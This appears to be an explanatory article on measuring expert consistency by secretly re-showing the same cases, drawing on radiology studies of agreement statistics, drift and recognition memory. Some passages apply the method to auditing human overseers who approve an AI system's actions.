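# Blinded Re-presentation of Repeated Cases to Human Judges

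## What repeated readings measure, and why the repeats are hidden

Blinded re-presentation measures how consistent an expert is. The expert judges a case and later judges it again without knowing it is a repeat. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest film in January and reports a suspicious shadow in the left lung. In June a colleague removes the patient's name, gives the film a new number and puts it in the radiologist's usual pile. She reads it as she would any other, and this time she reports that the lungs are clear. The film has not changed, so the difference must lie in the reader or in the conditions in which she read it.

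Researchers can tell that the two verdicts conflict even if they don't know whether the patient was ill. This is the method's main attraction in fields where the right answer is hard to find or never becomes known. It is also a limit, since a radiologist who overlooks the same shadow twice still counts as consistent.

Intra-observer agreement, or repeatability, is how often one judge gives the same verdict on the same case on two occasions. Inter-observer agreement, or reproducibility, is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same case. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) make the same distinction in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, for which they retested examiners after about seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. A repeat is a case shown again to a judge who has already given a verdict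 on it. The washout period is the time left between the two showings so that memory of the case can fade. Recognition is the judge's awareness of having seen that case before. Drift is a change in a judge's verdicts in one direction over time, such as calling more and more films suspicious. In random inconsistency, the judge's verdicts change about as often in one direction as in the other.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

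As an example with invented numbers, suppose the radiologist rereads 100 of the January films in June and must call each one either suspicious or clear.

| | June: suspicious | June: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: suspicious | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| January: clear | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

She gave the same verdict twice on 30 + 50 = 80 films, so her percent agreement is 80. The figure is easy to understand, but it flatters her somewhat, because even a reader who guessed would sometimes guess the same way twice. Cohen's kappa is an attempt to take this luck out. The radiologist called 40 percent of the films suspicious in January and 40 percent in June. If her June verdicts had no connection at all with her January verdicts, she would still call 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the films suspicious both times and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of them clear both times. Chance alone would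 therefore produce agreement on 0.52 of the films. Kappa is the agreement she achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that she could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Percent agreement can be high while kappa is low when nearly all cases fall into one category. *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards* reports that two readers of children's chest films in Kenya scored the technical quality of 2,716 images and agreed on 96.0 percent of them, yet their kappa was only 0.15. Since 2,600 of the images were adequate, two people who wrote "adequate" almost every time would agree almost every time. The two published figures imply that chance agreement was about 95 percent. The readers could therefore beat chance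 by only about 5 percentage points, and they achieved about 15 percent of that possible improvement.

Ulery and colleagues prefer percent agreement to kappa as their main measure because it only describes what happened, whereas any correction for chance requires a model of how randomness enters a decision. It is debatable what "agreement by luck" means for a radiologist who looked carefully at every film. Ulery and colleagues also point out that both measures, in their basic form, count every disagreement as equally serious. That matters once there are more than two possible verdicts. A radiologist in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* graded 1,208 films twice and put 69 percent of them in the same severity class both times. Another 30 percent moved by a single class and only eight films moved further, so percent agreement alone makes the readings look less consistent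 than they were.

Published studies often give both measures. In *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia*, eleven readers took a voluntary reassessment eight months after the project's readings began. On average, they agreed with their own earlier verdicts on 91 percent of a set of reference films (mean kappa 0.82). Different readers agreed with one another on 78 percent of the project's films (kappa 0.50). Experts commonly agree with themselves more than with their colleagues, but part of this gap may come from the films, since a reference set presumably contains clearer examples than a hospital's everyday films.

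### Random inconsistency and drift

In the invented table, the radiologist changed her mind on 20 films, ten in each direction. A second radiologist might also change her mind on 20 films out of 100.

| | June: suspicious | June: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: suspicious | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| January: clear | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Her percent agreement is again 80, and her kappa is about 0.60, marginally higher than the first radiologist's. The two women look alike on both measures, but the first radiologist's readings vary around a fixed standard, while the second's standard has changed. She called 31 films suspicious in January and 49 in June, so a patient with a borderline film is now considerably more likely to go for further tests.

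To detect drift, one compares the two cells in which the verdicts changed. If the changes were random, each would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 10 to 10 would be unremarkable, but one at least as lopsided as 19 to 1, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 25,000 trials. This comparison is called McNemar's test. It counts only changed verdicts, so a consistent judge provides little data for it. If the radiologist had changed her mind on just five films, all in the same direction, such a result would still occur by chance about once in 16 trials.

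Where verdicts are scores, researchers can test the average change instead. In *The grading model for the assessment of the total amount*, two radiologists each scored scar tissue in the lower spine after surgery for 32 patients, twice, three weeks apart. One radiologist's average score changed by 0.06 points between readings and the other's by 0.25, and neither shift was statistically significant. Individual scores changed much more, with standard deviations of 1.47 and 1.16 points for those changes. Random inconsistency would produce this pattern, but 32 patients are too few to exclude a modest drift. The second radiologist's data are compatible with an average shift of as much as two thirds of a point.

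Judges can drift within a single session. Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, discuss a reanalysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of six studies in which observers read long series of cases. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, readers either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms among the later cases. Either result would be expected if readers were becoming less willing to call a case abnormal. This shift did not appear in sessions of 27 or 50 cases. An investigator who puts all the repeats at the end of a long session may therefore mistake the effects of fatigue for a change over months.

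### The chest-film studies of the 1940s

The rereading of films began as a way to compare types of film. The number of chest X-rays grew enormously during the Second World War, and *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) recounts that the US veterans' administration wanted to know which type was best for finding tuberculosis. The radiologist Carl Birkelo and his colleagues published the main comparison in 1947. Their statistician, Yerushalmy, published a fuller analysis the same year in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947).

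The team X-rayed about 1,200 people, the entire population of a Veterans' Administration institution, with four techniques: two kinds of miniature film, a large paper negative and the conventional large celluloid film. Five expert radiologists and chest specialists met several times to agree on a common vocabulary, then read each set independently. Two to three months after finishing, they received the large celluloid films again.

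The experts differed widely even on the celluloid films, which most people regarded as the standard. Out of 1,256 films, one reader called 56 positive for tuberculosis and another called 100. If the celluloid verdicts of one expert, whom Yerushalmy identifies only as reader N, are taken as correct, N missed 27 and 30 percent of the positive cases on the two miniature films and 24 percent on the paper negatives. But N's first reading of the celluloid films also missed 22 percent of the cases N called positive on the second reading, so N's own inconsistency could explain nearly all of the apparent failure of the paper negatives. When Yerushalmy instead counted a case as positive only if at least three of the five readers had called it so, each of the three cheaper techniques missed 10 percent of the positive cases.

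For anyone who compares verdicts over time, the study's most useful lesson is probably that a difference between two techniques, or between two years, means little unless it is clearly larger than a judge's disagreement with himself on repeated cases.

The figure of 22 percent needs care, however, because its denominator is small. N called only 59 celluloid films positive. If that was the count on the second reading, 22 percent of it is 13 films. If N also made 13 changes in the opposite direction, N changed 26 verdicts out of 1,256, which gives a percent agreement of about 98 and a kappa of about 0.77. These figures rest on assumptions and are not Yerushalmy's, but they show that the same reader's consistency can look alarming or excellent depending on whether one counts all the films or only those somebody thought were abnormal.

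Yerushalmy also notes that when a survey only has to estimate how common a disease is, the sick people whom readers miss partly offset the healthy people they wrongly flag, so the total may be nearly right. This doesn't help when the survey must find the particular people who need further examination.

The San Francisco radiologist Henry Garland published a follow-up, *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949). Lysen summarizes the two reports as showing that readers disagreed with one another in roughly 30 percent of cases and with their own earlier readings in roughly 20 percent. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands repeated the work almost at once, and others found similar inconsistency in readings of coal miners' lung films, which could decide whether a man received compensation. Radiologists were not necessarily worse than other doctors. Their consistency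 was easier to check because a film can be shown to the same person again, whereas a physical examination cannot be preserved. Many radiologists refused to believe the statistics until they had reread a series of films themselves.

### The problem of memory

Yerushalmy's readers reread a complete set of films, and presumably knew they had read it before. He relied on a gap of two to three months to make the second reading independent of the first. The method's main difficulty is whether a gap in time is enough to do this.

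Haygood and Evans illustrate this with the experience of Haygood, a radiologist, as an observer in a colleague's experiment. She looked for small nodules on chest films under two viewing conditions. During the second round, she had marked two nodules on a film and was about to move on when she remembered seeing the film before and that it had three, so she kept searching until she found the third. Her two readings agreed, but because she had relied on memory, her colleague could not use the agreement to judge how well she could find nodules under the second condition.

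Remembering a case can also push a verdict the other way. A conscientious judge may try so hard to disregard what she remembers that she rejects a verdict she would otherwise have given. She may also confuse the film with a similar one and repeat a verdict that belonged to a different patient. Evidence on the size of these effects is mixed. Having seen a case before may even influence a judge who is unaware of having seen it.

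An investigator has to show the judge the same cases twice to hold the material constant. Using new cases on the second occasion would avoid the effects of memory, but it would make a change in her answers hard to interpret. If the radiologist calls 40 percent of one batch suspicious in January and 49 percent of a different batch in June, she may have changed her standard, or the June patients may have been sicker. The investigator therefore repeats cases and tries to keep the judge from recognizing them by using washout periods, assigning new case numbers and mixing old cases in among fresh ones.

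The same difficulty arises for overseers of AI, meaning people who review, approve, rate or flag what an AI system does. Suppose an overseer approves 70 percent of a system's proposed actions in spring and 85 percent in autumn. The system may have improved, or she may have grown more lenient. An auditor cannot tell which from the approval rates alone, because the cases changed too. The auditor can instead show her some of the spring cases again and use her earlier verdicts as a baseline. If she now approves many actions she once rejected, and rarely rejects ones she once approved, her standard has probably loosened. But if she remembers rejecting an action, she may reject it again for that reason alone. The auditor would then find a steady standard on the old cases even though the overseer had become more lenient on new ones, where she has no earlier verdict to remember.

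## How well experts recognize cases they have judged before

The risk that memory will distort a repeat reading depends partly on how often experts recognize an old case. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists. In the usual experiment, a radiologist looks at a batch of X-rays and later sees a second batch, in which about half the films are repeats and the rest are new films, called foils. For each film in the second batch, she says whether she has seen it before.

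Without foils, a radiologist who answered "yes" every time would appear to have a perfect memory. Researchers therefore count both her hits (repeats she correctly calls old) and her false alarms (foils she wrongly calls old). If she says yes to 69 percent of the repeats and 38 percent of the foils, she is right about 69 percent of the repeats and 62 percent of the foils, or about 65 percent of all the films, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

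### Recognition after minutes or days

In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (2016), Evans, Marom and colleagues showed twelve radiologists 72 chest films for three seconds each and told them to memorize the films for a test. The test followed immediately and mixed 36 of those films with 36 new ones. The radiologists read about 140 chest films a week at work, yet on average they scored only ten percentage points higher than twelve people with no medical training, who correctly sorted 55 percent of the films as seen or new.

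In a second experiment, eleven radiologists did the same with skeletal films of skulls, knees, spines and other body parts. Evans and colleagues reported a score of 72 percent, but the hit and false-alarm rates in the same paper (73 and 19 percent) work out to 77 percent. By either figure, the skeletal films were easier to recognize than the chest films.

Haygood and Evans describe an older experiment with even shorter viewing times, published by Hillard and colleagues in 1985. Fifteen radiologists, from first-year residents to senior staff, saw 20 chest films for half a second each and then tried to pick them out from a set of 40. Scores ranged from 45 to 71 percent, depending on the readers' seniority and whether the films were normal.

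Schill, Wolfe and Brady (2021), in *Relationships between expertise and distinctiveness*, showed 32 radiologists a continuous series of mammograms for three seconds each. Some images came back after three others and some after thirty, and the radiologists rated how sure they were that they had seen each one before. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen repeat would get a more confident "seen before" rating than a randomly chosen new image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists scored 0.85 after three images and 0.75 after thirty, which shows that their memory weakened within minutes.

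In most repeat-reading studies, experts search each film and give a verdict. Ryan, Haygood and colleagues (2011), in *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, asked 24 experienced radiologists to judge whether the tip of a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, lay in the intended vein or a neighboring one. One to three days later, the radiologists saw a second set in which the researchers had replaced half the films. They classified 67 percent correctly as repeated or new, but they were seldom sure. Of the 20 repeats, the average reader marked only 2.5 as "definitely included" at one of the two centers and 4.9 at the other. Random use of the six-point scale would have put 3.3 in that category. Most of the correct answers came at lower levels of confidence, which suggests a vague sense of familiarity more than a clear memory.

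In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013), Haygood, Liu and colleagues had thirteen radiologists look for nodules in two sets of 40 chest films, with 20 films common to both. The readers had up to 40 seconds for each film and sorted 60.7 percent correctly as old or new. The eight who knew in advance that their memory would be tested scored 58 percent, and the five who did not know scored 65 percent, but with so few readers that difference could easily be due to chance. If the result holds more widely, judges who suspect that cases will come back can't do much to remember them, at least when the cases are chest films.

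The newest experiment comes closest to ordinary work. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether radiologists might identify patients in anonymized research data. They invited radiologists to try an online reporting tool and did not mention memory. Each reader filled in a structured report on ten chest films, each with an invented patient name and a short clinical history. At least a day later, and typically after about 35 hours, the reader saw twelve films, half of them from patients in the first session. Readers said they remembered 50 percent of these patients and 20 percent of the patients they had never seen, so about 65 percent of their answers were correct.

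This score is not directly comparable with the others because each patient's second film was a follow-up, not the same image, which presumably made recognition harder. But the readers had only ten patients to remember, and the main analysis covers just 33 of the 76 readers who finished. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that these 33 may have been the more attentive ones. Readers correctly recognized a patient in 99 cases, but they could also give the patient's invented name or position in the first series in only five of them.

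### Recognition after weeks or years

Evans and colleagues also tested their eleven radiologists with a different set of skeletal films. The radiologists again saw 72 films for three seconds each, but were tested 27 to 68 days later, about 50 days on average. They called 47 percent of the repeats old and 47 percent of the foils old, so their recognition had fallen to the level of guessing. The published standard error implies that the true average lies roughly between 48 and 52 percent correct, a fairly precise estimate for such a small group.

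Intensive care doctors did little better than guessing when asked which chest films they had seen two months earlier. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, tested whether a training course improved the diagnosis of acute lung failure. They used the same twelve chest films before and after the course, so they needed to know whether memory could explain any improvement. They e-mailed the films to 24 other doctors and two months later sent them again with twelve new ones. These doctors correctly identified 51.9 percent of the films as old or new, when guessing would give about 50 percent. With 24 doctors, the result is compatible with a true rate between about 48 and 56 percent.

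This check only partly answers Peng and colleagues' question about their own study. The doctors in the main experiment had spent at least an hour and a half in a course discussing all twelve films until they reached a consensus. The 24 doctors in the memory test had not taken this course, so they had much less reason to remember the films.

Hardesty and colleagues tested the longest interval, two to three years, in a 2005 experiment that Haygood and Evans also describe. They gave four radiologists 33 mammograms. Each radiologist had already read seven of these in clinical practice, and all seven showed a cancer, which the radiologist had found in five cases and missed in two. The four had 28 chances in total to recognize an old case, and did so once. The radiologist who recognized the case gave it a different verdict from the original, and *Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary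 nodules* likewise reports no convincing evidence that recognizing a film changes how a radiologist interprets it.

The table compares experiments with available hit and false-alarm rates. The rates for Haygood and colleagues and for Peng and colleagues are calculated from the published numbers of correct answers.

| Experiment | Interval | Hits | False alarms | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
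| Evans and colleagues, skeletal films | none | 73% | 19% | 54 |
| Evans and colleagues, chest films | none | 69% | 38% | 31 |
| Haygood and colleagues, chest films | between two readings | 57% | 36% | 21 |
| Fink and colleagues, chest films | a day or more | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Evans and colleagues, skeletal films | about 50 days | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| Peng and colleagues, chest films | two months | 55% | 51% | 4 |

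The hit rates alone would be misleading. The doctors in Peng's test said they recognized 55 percent of the old films after two months, more than the radiologists in Fink's experiment recognized after a day or two. But Peng's doctors also said they recognized about half of the films they had never seen.

### Why X-rays are harder to remember than photographs

These scores are low compared with memory for everyday pictures. In a 1973 experiment, which Haygood and Evans summarize, Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, and several days later they recognized them with 83 percent accuracy. Brady and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 objects over five hours and then asked them to choose the one they had seen from a pair. They were right 92 percent of the time when the other object was of a completely different kind, and 87 percent of the time even when both pictures showed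 the same dining table, with one chair pulled out in only one of them.

Choosing from a pair is easier than judging one picture at a time, but this difference explains only a small part of the gap. Under the standard model of recognition, someone who sorts 65 percent of single chest films correctly would get about 71 percent right with pairs.

Radiologists remember everyday scenes about as well as other people do. The twelve who sorted 65 percent of the chest films correctly also took the same test with photographs of beaches, mountains, cities, forests and rooms, and scored 85 percent. People without medical training scored 81 percent on the photographs, which was not significantly different. An earlier paper, *Does visual expertise improve visual recognition memory?* (Evans, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), reported a similar pattern in radiologists and in cytologists, who search cell samples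 for signs of cancer. The radiologists remembered mammograms better than laypeople did, but far less well than they remembered everyday scenes and objects.

X-rays of the same part of the body are probably hard to recognize because they look so much alike. Nearly every chest film shows two lungs, a heart and twelve pairs of ribs in shades of gray, so a radiologist has to remember something about a film that the others lack. Schill and colleagues give the example of a list of thirty animal names that also contains the word "bread". People remember "bread" best, even if it comes first, before they know it will be the odd one out. According to most theories of memory, similar items interfere with one another when a person tries to retrieve them, and an unusual feature reduces the interference.

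If this is right, photographs should be harder to recognize when they all show the same kind of thing. Evans and colleagues tested this using only photographs of forests. The forests varied, with palms, conifers and orchards in every season, but radiologists sorted only 67 percent of the photographs correctly, about the same as for chest films. According to Haygood and Evans, Vogt and Magnussen found something similar with photographs of doors. Recognition fell from 85 to 65 percent when they removed distinctive details such as a decorative handle.

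Expertise makes up for some of this similarity, because radiologists notice differences between films that a layperson would miss. But it helps less than it does in chess, where masters have an exceptional memory for positions from real games. Evans and colleagues suggest this is because chess masters learn particular recurring arrangements of pieces, while radiologists learn to recognize a disease in patients whose films all look somewhat different. Radiologists may not need to remember any one film to do that.

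### Which cases experts remember

Haygood's own experience shows that some cases can be much easier to recognize than others. Her dictation system sometimes let her reopen a film in the second or so after she had reported on it. Several times she didn't recognize the film and dictated a new report, and an administrator had to call to ask which report she wanted to keep. These were usually chest films with no striking findings. But when she once opened an X-ray of a forearm taken four years earlier, she immediately remembered the patient's name and type of tumor. The case fascinated her as a radiologist because a kidney cancer had spread to the bone and needed so much blood that the channel for the bone's artery had visibly widened.

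The experiments support her impression that unusual findings are memorable. Ryan and colleagues found that radiologists were better at telling whether they had seen a film before when it had more incidental abnormalities or more striking ones. A possible lung cancer helped more than a slightly curved spine, which is common and harmless.

However, a finding has to be unusual within the batch to make a film easier to recognize. In Ryan's experiment, a central line in the wrong vein did not help readers recognize a film. Radiologists seldom see this in practice, but it appeared in half the films. Haygood and Evans suspect that it would have been more memorable if only 5 or 10 percent of the films had shown it, though they know of no test of this. In a repeat-reading study, then, the abnormality that judges are looking for may be less memorable than something incidental, such as an old fracture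 or an odd-looking vein.

Some features are memorable only to experts. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists remembered images with a visible cancer better than normal images when thirty other images had come in between. People without medical training remembered the normal images slightly better, probably because these happened to differ more from one another. When a woman had cancer in one breast, radiologists remembered images of her healthy breast no better than normal images, apparently because they needed a particular spot to remember.

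Hillard's results also suggest that training matters. Senior radiologists correctly classified 71 percent of abnormal films but only 48 percent of normal ones, while first-year residents correctly classified 55 percent of abnormal films and 67 percent of normal ones. Hillard and colleagues thought that radiologists gradually develop a mental picture of a normal chest, after which only departures from it stand out. The comparison is only suggestive because it involved just six senior radiologists and five residents.

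Some of the apparent advantage of abnormal films may not be due to memory. *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* reports that readers recognized 67 percent of the repeats with nodules and 48 percent of those without, a highly significant difference. Subtracting the repeats from the paper's totals shows that the same readers also wrongly judged 41 percent of the new films with nodules to be repeats, and 30 percent of those without. They were more inclined to call a film familiar if it had a nodule, whether or not they had seen it. The difference between hits and false alarms was 26 points for films with nodules and 18 points for films without, an advantage of 8 points rather than the 19 suggested by the hit rates alone.

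### Predicting which cases experts will remember

Investigators could leave out memorable cases if they could identify them in advance. Evans and colleagues asked three chest radiologists who had not taken part in the chest experiment to sort its 108 films into three equal groups: easy, intermediate and hard to recognize. The radiologists largely agreed, placing 77 of the films in the same group, and they tended to expect abnormal films to be easier. But the experiment's readers had correctly classified 68 percent of the films predicted to be easy, 67 percent of the intermediate ones and 61 percent of the hard ones, and the predictions did not correlate significantly with performance.

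Predictions for the skeletal films were more successful. The readers had correctly classified 86 percent of the films that three radiologists considered easy, 77 percent of the intermediate ones and 68 percent of the hard ones. The researchers suggest that the chest films may have been so hard to remember that there was little to predict. Chest specialists with unlimited time may also have noticed subtle findings that other radiologists missed in three seconds. The radiologists who sorted the skeletal films had been readers in that experiment three months earlier, so what they had found memorable may have influenced their sorting, though the researchers think this unlikely.

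The contrast between the two sets is probably weaker than it looks. The correlation was 0.15 for the chest films and 0.23 for the skeletal films (ignoring the sign, which only reflects how the groups were numbered). There were twice as many skeletal films, and a correlation of 0.15 across that many would also have been statistically significant. Each film's score was also rather noisy, because it was based on about eight readers' answers for a chest film and fewer than four for a skeletal film. Experts may therefore be able to predict memorability to some extent in both sets. Even a correlation of 0.23, though, means that the predictions accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how well readers recognized the skeletal films. An investigator can reasonably ask a colleague to remove the most eye-catching cases, but shouldn't assume that nobody will recognize the rest.

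### Cases that experts study at length

One objection to these experiments is that three seconds is very little time. A radiologist may study a difficult case for several minutes, describe it in writing and discuss it with a colleague. Haygood and Evans expect longer viewing to improve memory because it gives the radiologist more chance to notice something interesting and look at it repeatedly.

Radiologists who read or reported on chest films in the ordinary way and were tested a few days later sorted 61 to 67 percent correctly, much like those who saw chest films for three seconds and were tested at once. The comparison isn't clean, because the longer viewing may have made up for some forgetting. But it suggests that routine chest films are hard to remember even after a proper reading.

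The evidence is thinner for intervals of several weeks, which many investigators would like to use. The finding that recognition falls to chance after about 50 days rests on eleven radiologists who saw each film for three seconds. Peng's doctors received their films by e-mail and had no particular reason to study them closely. Hardesty's radiologists had read their cases carefully, but two or three years passed before they saw them again. None of these experiments shows whether an expert would recognize a case after two months if she had spent ten minutes on it.

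Nearly all of these experiments also used a single image for each case, whereas a radiologist often sees several, such as an ankle from the front, from the side and at an angle. Haygood and Evans point out that nobody knows how seeing several views affects memory. Recognition might well be better, because more views offer more details to remember. All of these experiments also tested memory for images, not for written cases.

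An average can hide a few cases that experts remember well. If each of the eleven radiologists in the 50-day test had vividly remembered one of the 36 old skeletal films and guessed at the others, the average score would have risen by less than one percentage point, too little for an experiment of that size to detect. A score at chance level therefore shows that experts had forgotten most of the films, but it cannot rule out their remembering an occasional case like Haygood's forearm.

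## How memory of a case changes the second verdict

Remembering a case distorts a repeat reading only if it changes the second verdict. A radiologist may remember seeing a film but not what she concluded about it, or she may remember her conclusion and still judge the film afresh. Memory can change the second verdict in at least four ways.

### Four ways the first showing can affect the second verdict

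The most obvious way memory changes the second verdict is copying, in which the judge recognizes the case, recalls her first verdict and gives it again. Any of these steps can fail. If she recognizes 60 percent of the repeats, recalls her verdict on half of those and follows it two times out of three, she copies on only 20 percent of the repeats. Copying need not be lazy or dishonest. When Haygood searched for the third nodule she remembered, she was reading more carefully than she otherwise would have, and the nodule may well have been real.

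A judge can also overcorrect and avoid a verdict because she remembers giving it. This makes her look less consistent than she is.

Third, the judge may mistake the case in front of her for a different one and give the verdict she remembers from that case. If the case in front of her is a filler, the mistake does not affect her measured consistency, because the investigator leaves fillers out of the agreement analysis. But if she mistakes one repeated case for another, her two verdicts on the case in front of her agree only by chance.

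The fourth is unrecognized influence, where the first showing affects the second verdict although the judge has no sense of having seen the case. Haygood and Evans cite a well-established finding in psychology that people handle material more easily if they have met it before, even when they can neither recall nor recognize it. A radiologist might therefore read a repeated film faster without knowing why. Nobody has measured how common this is with medical images. Faster reading would not necessarily change her verdict, but it might if her eye went straight to a faint shadow she would otherwise have missed.

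### How copying hides inconsistency and drift

A simple model shows how much copying matters. Let A be the agreement a judge would show if she had no memory of the cases, and let m be the share of repeats on which memory makes her copy her first verdict. She agrees with herself on all the copied cases and on a share A of the rest, so:

observed agreement = m + (1 − m)A

If a judge would repeat her verdict on 85% of cases when judging them afresh (A = 0.85), and she copies her remembered verdict on 20% of cases (m = 0.20), observed agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.88. Copying raises her apparent consistency by only three percentage points, because she would have given the same verdict on most of the copied cases anyway.

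The effect on drift is larger. Suppose an auditor shows an overseer 200 of an AI system's proposed actions for a second time. Without memory, she would change 30 verdicts, 25 from rejection to approval and 5 from approval to rejection. Her approvals would rise by 20, or 10 percent of the cases. Now suppose she copies her old verdict on 40 of the 200, and these 40 are typical of the whole set. They include 6 of the verdicts she would have changed, 5 toward approval and 1 toward rejection. The auditor sees 20 changes toward approval and 4 toward rejection, a net rise of 16, or 8 percent. When the copied cases are typical, copying on a share m of the cases always shrinks the measured shift by the same share.

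The changes still favor approval five to one, so the direction of the drift is still clear, but the auditor has fewer changes as evidence. By McNemar's test, a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 5 would occur by chance about once in 3,000 trials, and one at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 about once in 650. With fewer repeats, the same loss could easily make a significant result insignificant.

Kappa rises too, and it follows the same formula as percent agreement as long as the judge's overall mix of verdicts stays the same. If a radiologist with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.58 copied her first verdict on a fifth of her films, she would appear to have 84 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.67. Kappa rises more than percent agreement in this example because it starts further from 1.

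Overcorrection lowers agreement, and it takes far fewer cases than copying to change it by the same amount. In the overseer's case, copying on 40 actions removes 6 disagreements. If she also reversed her old verdict on just 7 others to avoid copying, she would add about 6 disagreements, and her agreement would return to 85 percent. Even an auditor who knew her true consistency would conclude that memory had no effect, when it had determined nearly a quarter of her verdicts. Reversals can also look like drift. If she approved most of the actions the first time, most of her reversals would be rejections, and she would appear to have become stricter.

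### When the remembered cases are easier or harder than the rest

The model assumes that the verdicts a judge copies from memory would otherwise have been as likely to change as any others, which may not be true. If she remembers mainly the easy cases, on which she would have given the same verdict anyway, copying makes little difference to the results. If she remembers mainly the borderline cases she agonized over, copying hides many more changes of verdict than the formula predicts.

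The table shows how the overseer's results change when she copies her first verdict on 40 of the 200 actions. In each row, the remaining changes are still five to one in favor of approval.

| The 40 copied cases | Changes hidden | Observed agreement | Observed shift (true shift 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: she would have changed none | 0 | 85% | 10% |
| Typical: she would have changed 6 | 6 | 88% | 8% |
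| Hard: she would have changed 20 | 20 | 95% | about 3% |

If a judge copies a share m of their first verdicts, agreement rises by m times the fraction of those copied verdicts that would otherwise have changed. An auditor therefore needs to know which verdicts the judge copied as well as how many.

Either pattern is plausible. Radiologists remember striking abnormalities, which are often easy to interpret. But the striking feature may be irrelevant to the question. An old rib fracture can make a chest film memorable without making it any clearer whether there is a nodule behind the heart. People also tend to spend longer on difficult cases, which should help them remember those cases. Memory of hard cases is probably the more serious worry for an overseer who writes a long justification whenever she is unsure, because a change in her standard would show first on those cases.

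### Scans reread after two days and after a month

The most striking evidence that memory changes verdicts was accidental. Haygood and Evans describe an experiment by Kallergi, an imaging researcher, to test whether a detailed head-and-neck scan helped doctors assess patients with thyroid cancer. The scans were PET/CTs, which combine an anatomical picture with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Two readers first interpreted only the whole-body scans. After a gap, they were to interpret them again together with the head-and-neck scans.

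Kallergi went out of town right after the first reading, and when she returned, the readers had already done the second, within two days. She told them that their memory of the first reading would probably influence the results. They said they had not remembered the cases, but she persuaded them to wait a month and read the combined scans again. The results of the first two readings were similar, and both differed significantly from the third.

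The similarity is suspicious because the readers had an extra scan the second time. *Recurrent Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis* (Chatziioannou, Georgakopoulos and colleagues, 2014), which Kallergi co-authored, suggests how much such a scan can add. Two observers read the scans of 43 patients whose thyroid cancer might have returned. Their score for detecting it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.69 with the whole-body scan alone to 0.96 with both scans. They also found 37 percent more suspicious spots in the patients who did have cancer. If the extra scan was as informative in Kallergi's experiment, the second reading should have looked quite different from the first. Apparently the readers stayed close to the conclusions they had reached two days earlier and made little use of the new information.

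Other explanations are possible. The third reading was the readers' second attempt at the combined scans, so practice may have changed their verdicts. Their standards may also have shifted during the month, which would make two readings in the same week agree better than two readings a month apart, even if the readers remembered nothing. A cleaner experiment would have randomly assigned some readers to repeat the task after two days and others after a month, but this was hardly possible with only two readers.

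It is also uncertain whether the readers were unaware of the influence. Kallergi did not test whether they recognized the cases, and they had some reason to insist that no harm was done, because they had just annoyed the head of the project by working too fast. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite the experiment as showing that a two-day gap created memory bias. That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two people.

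### Whether experts are more consistent on films they recognize

Haygood and her collaborators tested for the effect differently. If judges copy their old verdicts when they recognize a film, they should be more consistent on the repeats they recognize than on those they don't.

Haygood and Evans first checked whether readers were more consistent on films they recognized with the 24 radiologists in the central-line experiment, each of whom saw 20 repeats. The radiologists were no more consistent on those films. If anything, they were slightly less consistent, though the difference was not statistically significant.

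The team then did the same with thirteen radiologists who had looked for nodules on two occasions a few days apart, again with 20 repeats each. They analyzed the data in six ways, and in five they found no significant link between recognizing a film and reading it consistently. The sixth analysis left out films that readers had marked as only "possibly" included or not included in the first set, and in it readers were slightly more consistent on the films they recognized (p = 0.04).

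This one result is hard to interpret. If recognition made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about one time in five. The six analyses used the same readings, so the true figure is lower, but chance is still a reasonable explanation. But an effect of recognition should show most clearly when the readers' least certain answers are excluded, and the sixth analysis was one that excluded them.

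The larger problem is that neither study had much chance of detecting a moderate effect. The thirteen nodule readers provided 260 pairs of verdicts. In what appear to be the same readings, Haygood and colleagues found that the radiologists called 57 percent of the repeats old. Suppose they copied their earlier verdict on 20 percent of all the repeats, all of them among those they called old, and that without memory they would have agreed with themselves 85 percent of the time. They would then have agreed with themselves on about 90 percent of the repeats they called old and 85 percent of the others. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would find that difference significant only about one time in four. The central-line study, with 480 pairs, would find it about three times in ten.

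Many of the readers' correct "old" calls were also lucky guesses, since the nodule readers called 36 percent of the new films old. If they guessed at the same rate on repeats they had forgotten, they truly recognized only about a third of the repeats. Even if they had copied their first verdict on every repeat they recognized, the study would have had little more than a 50 percent chance of detecting it. These calculations treat each pair of verdicts as independent, but pairs from the same radiologist or the same film tend to resemble one another, which probably makes the true chance of detection even lower.

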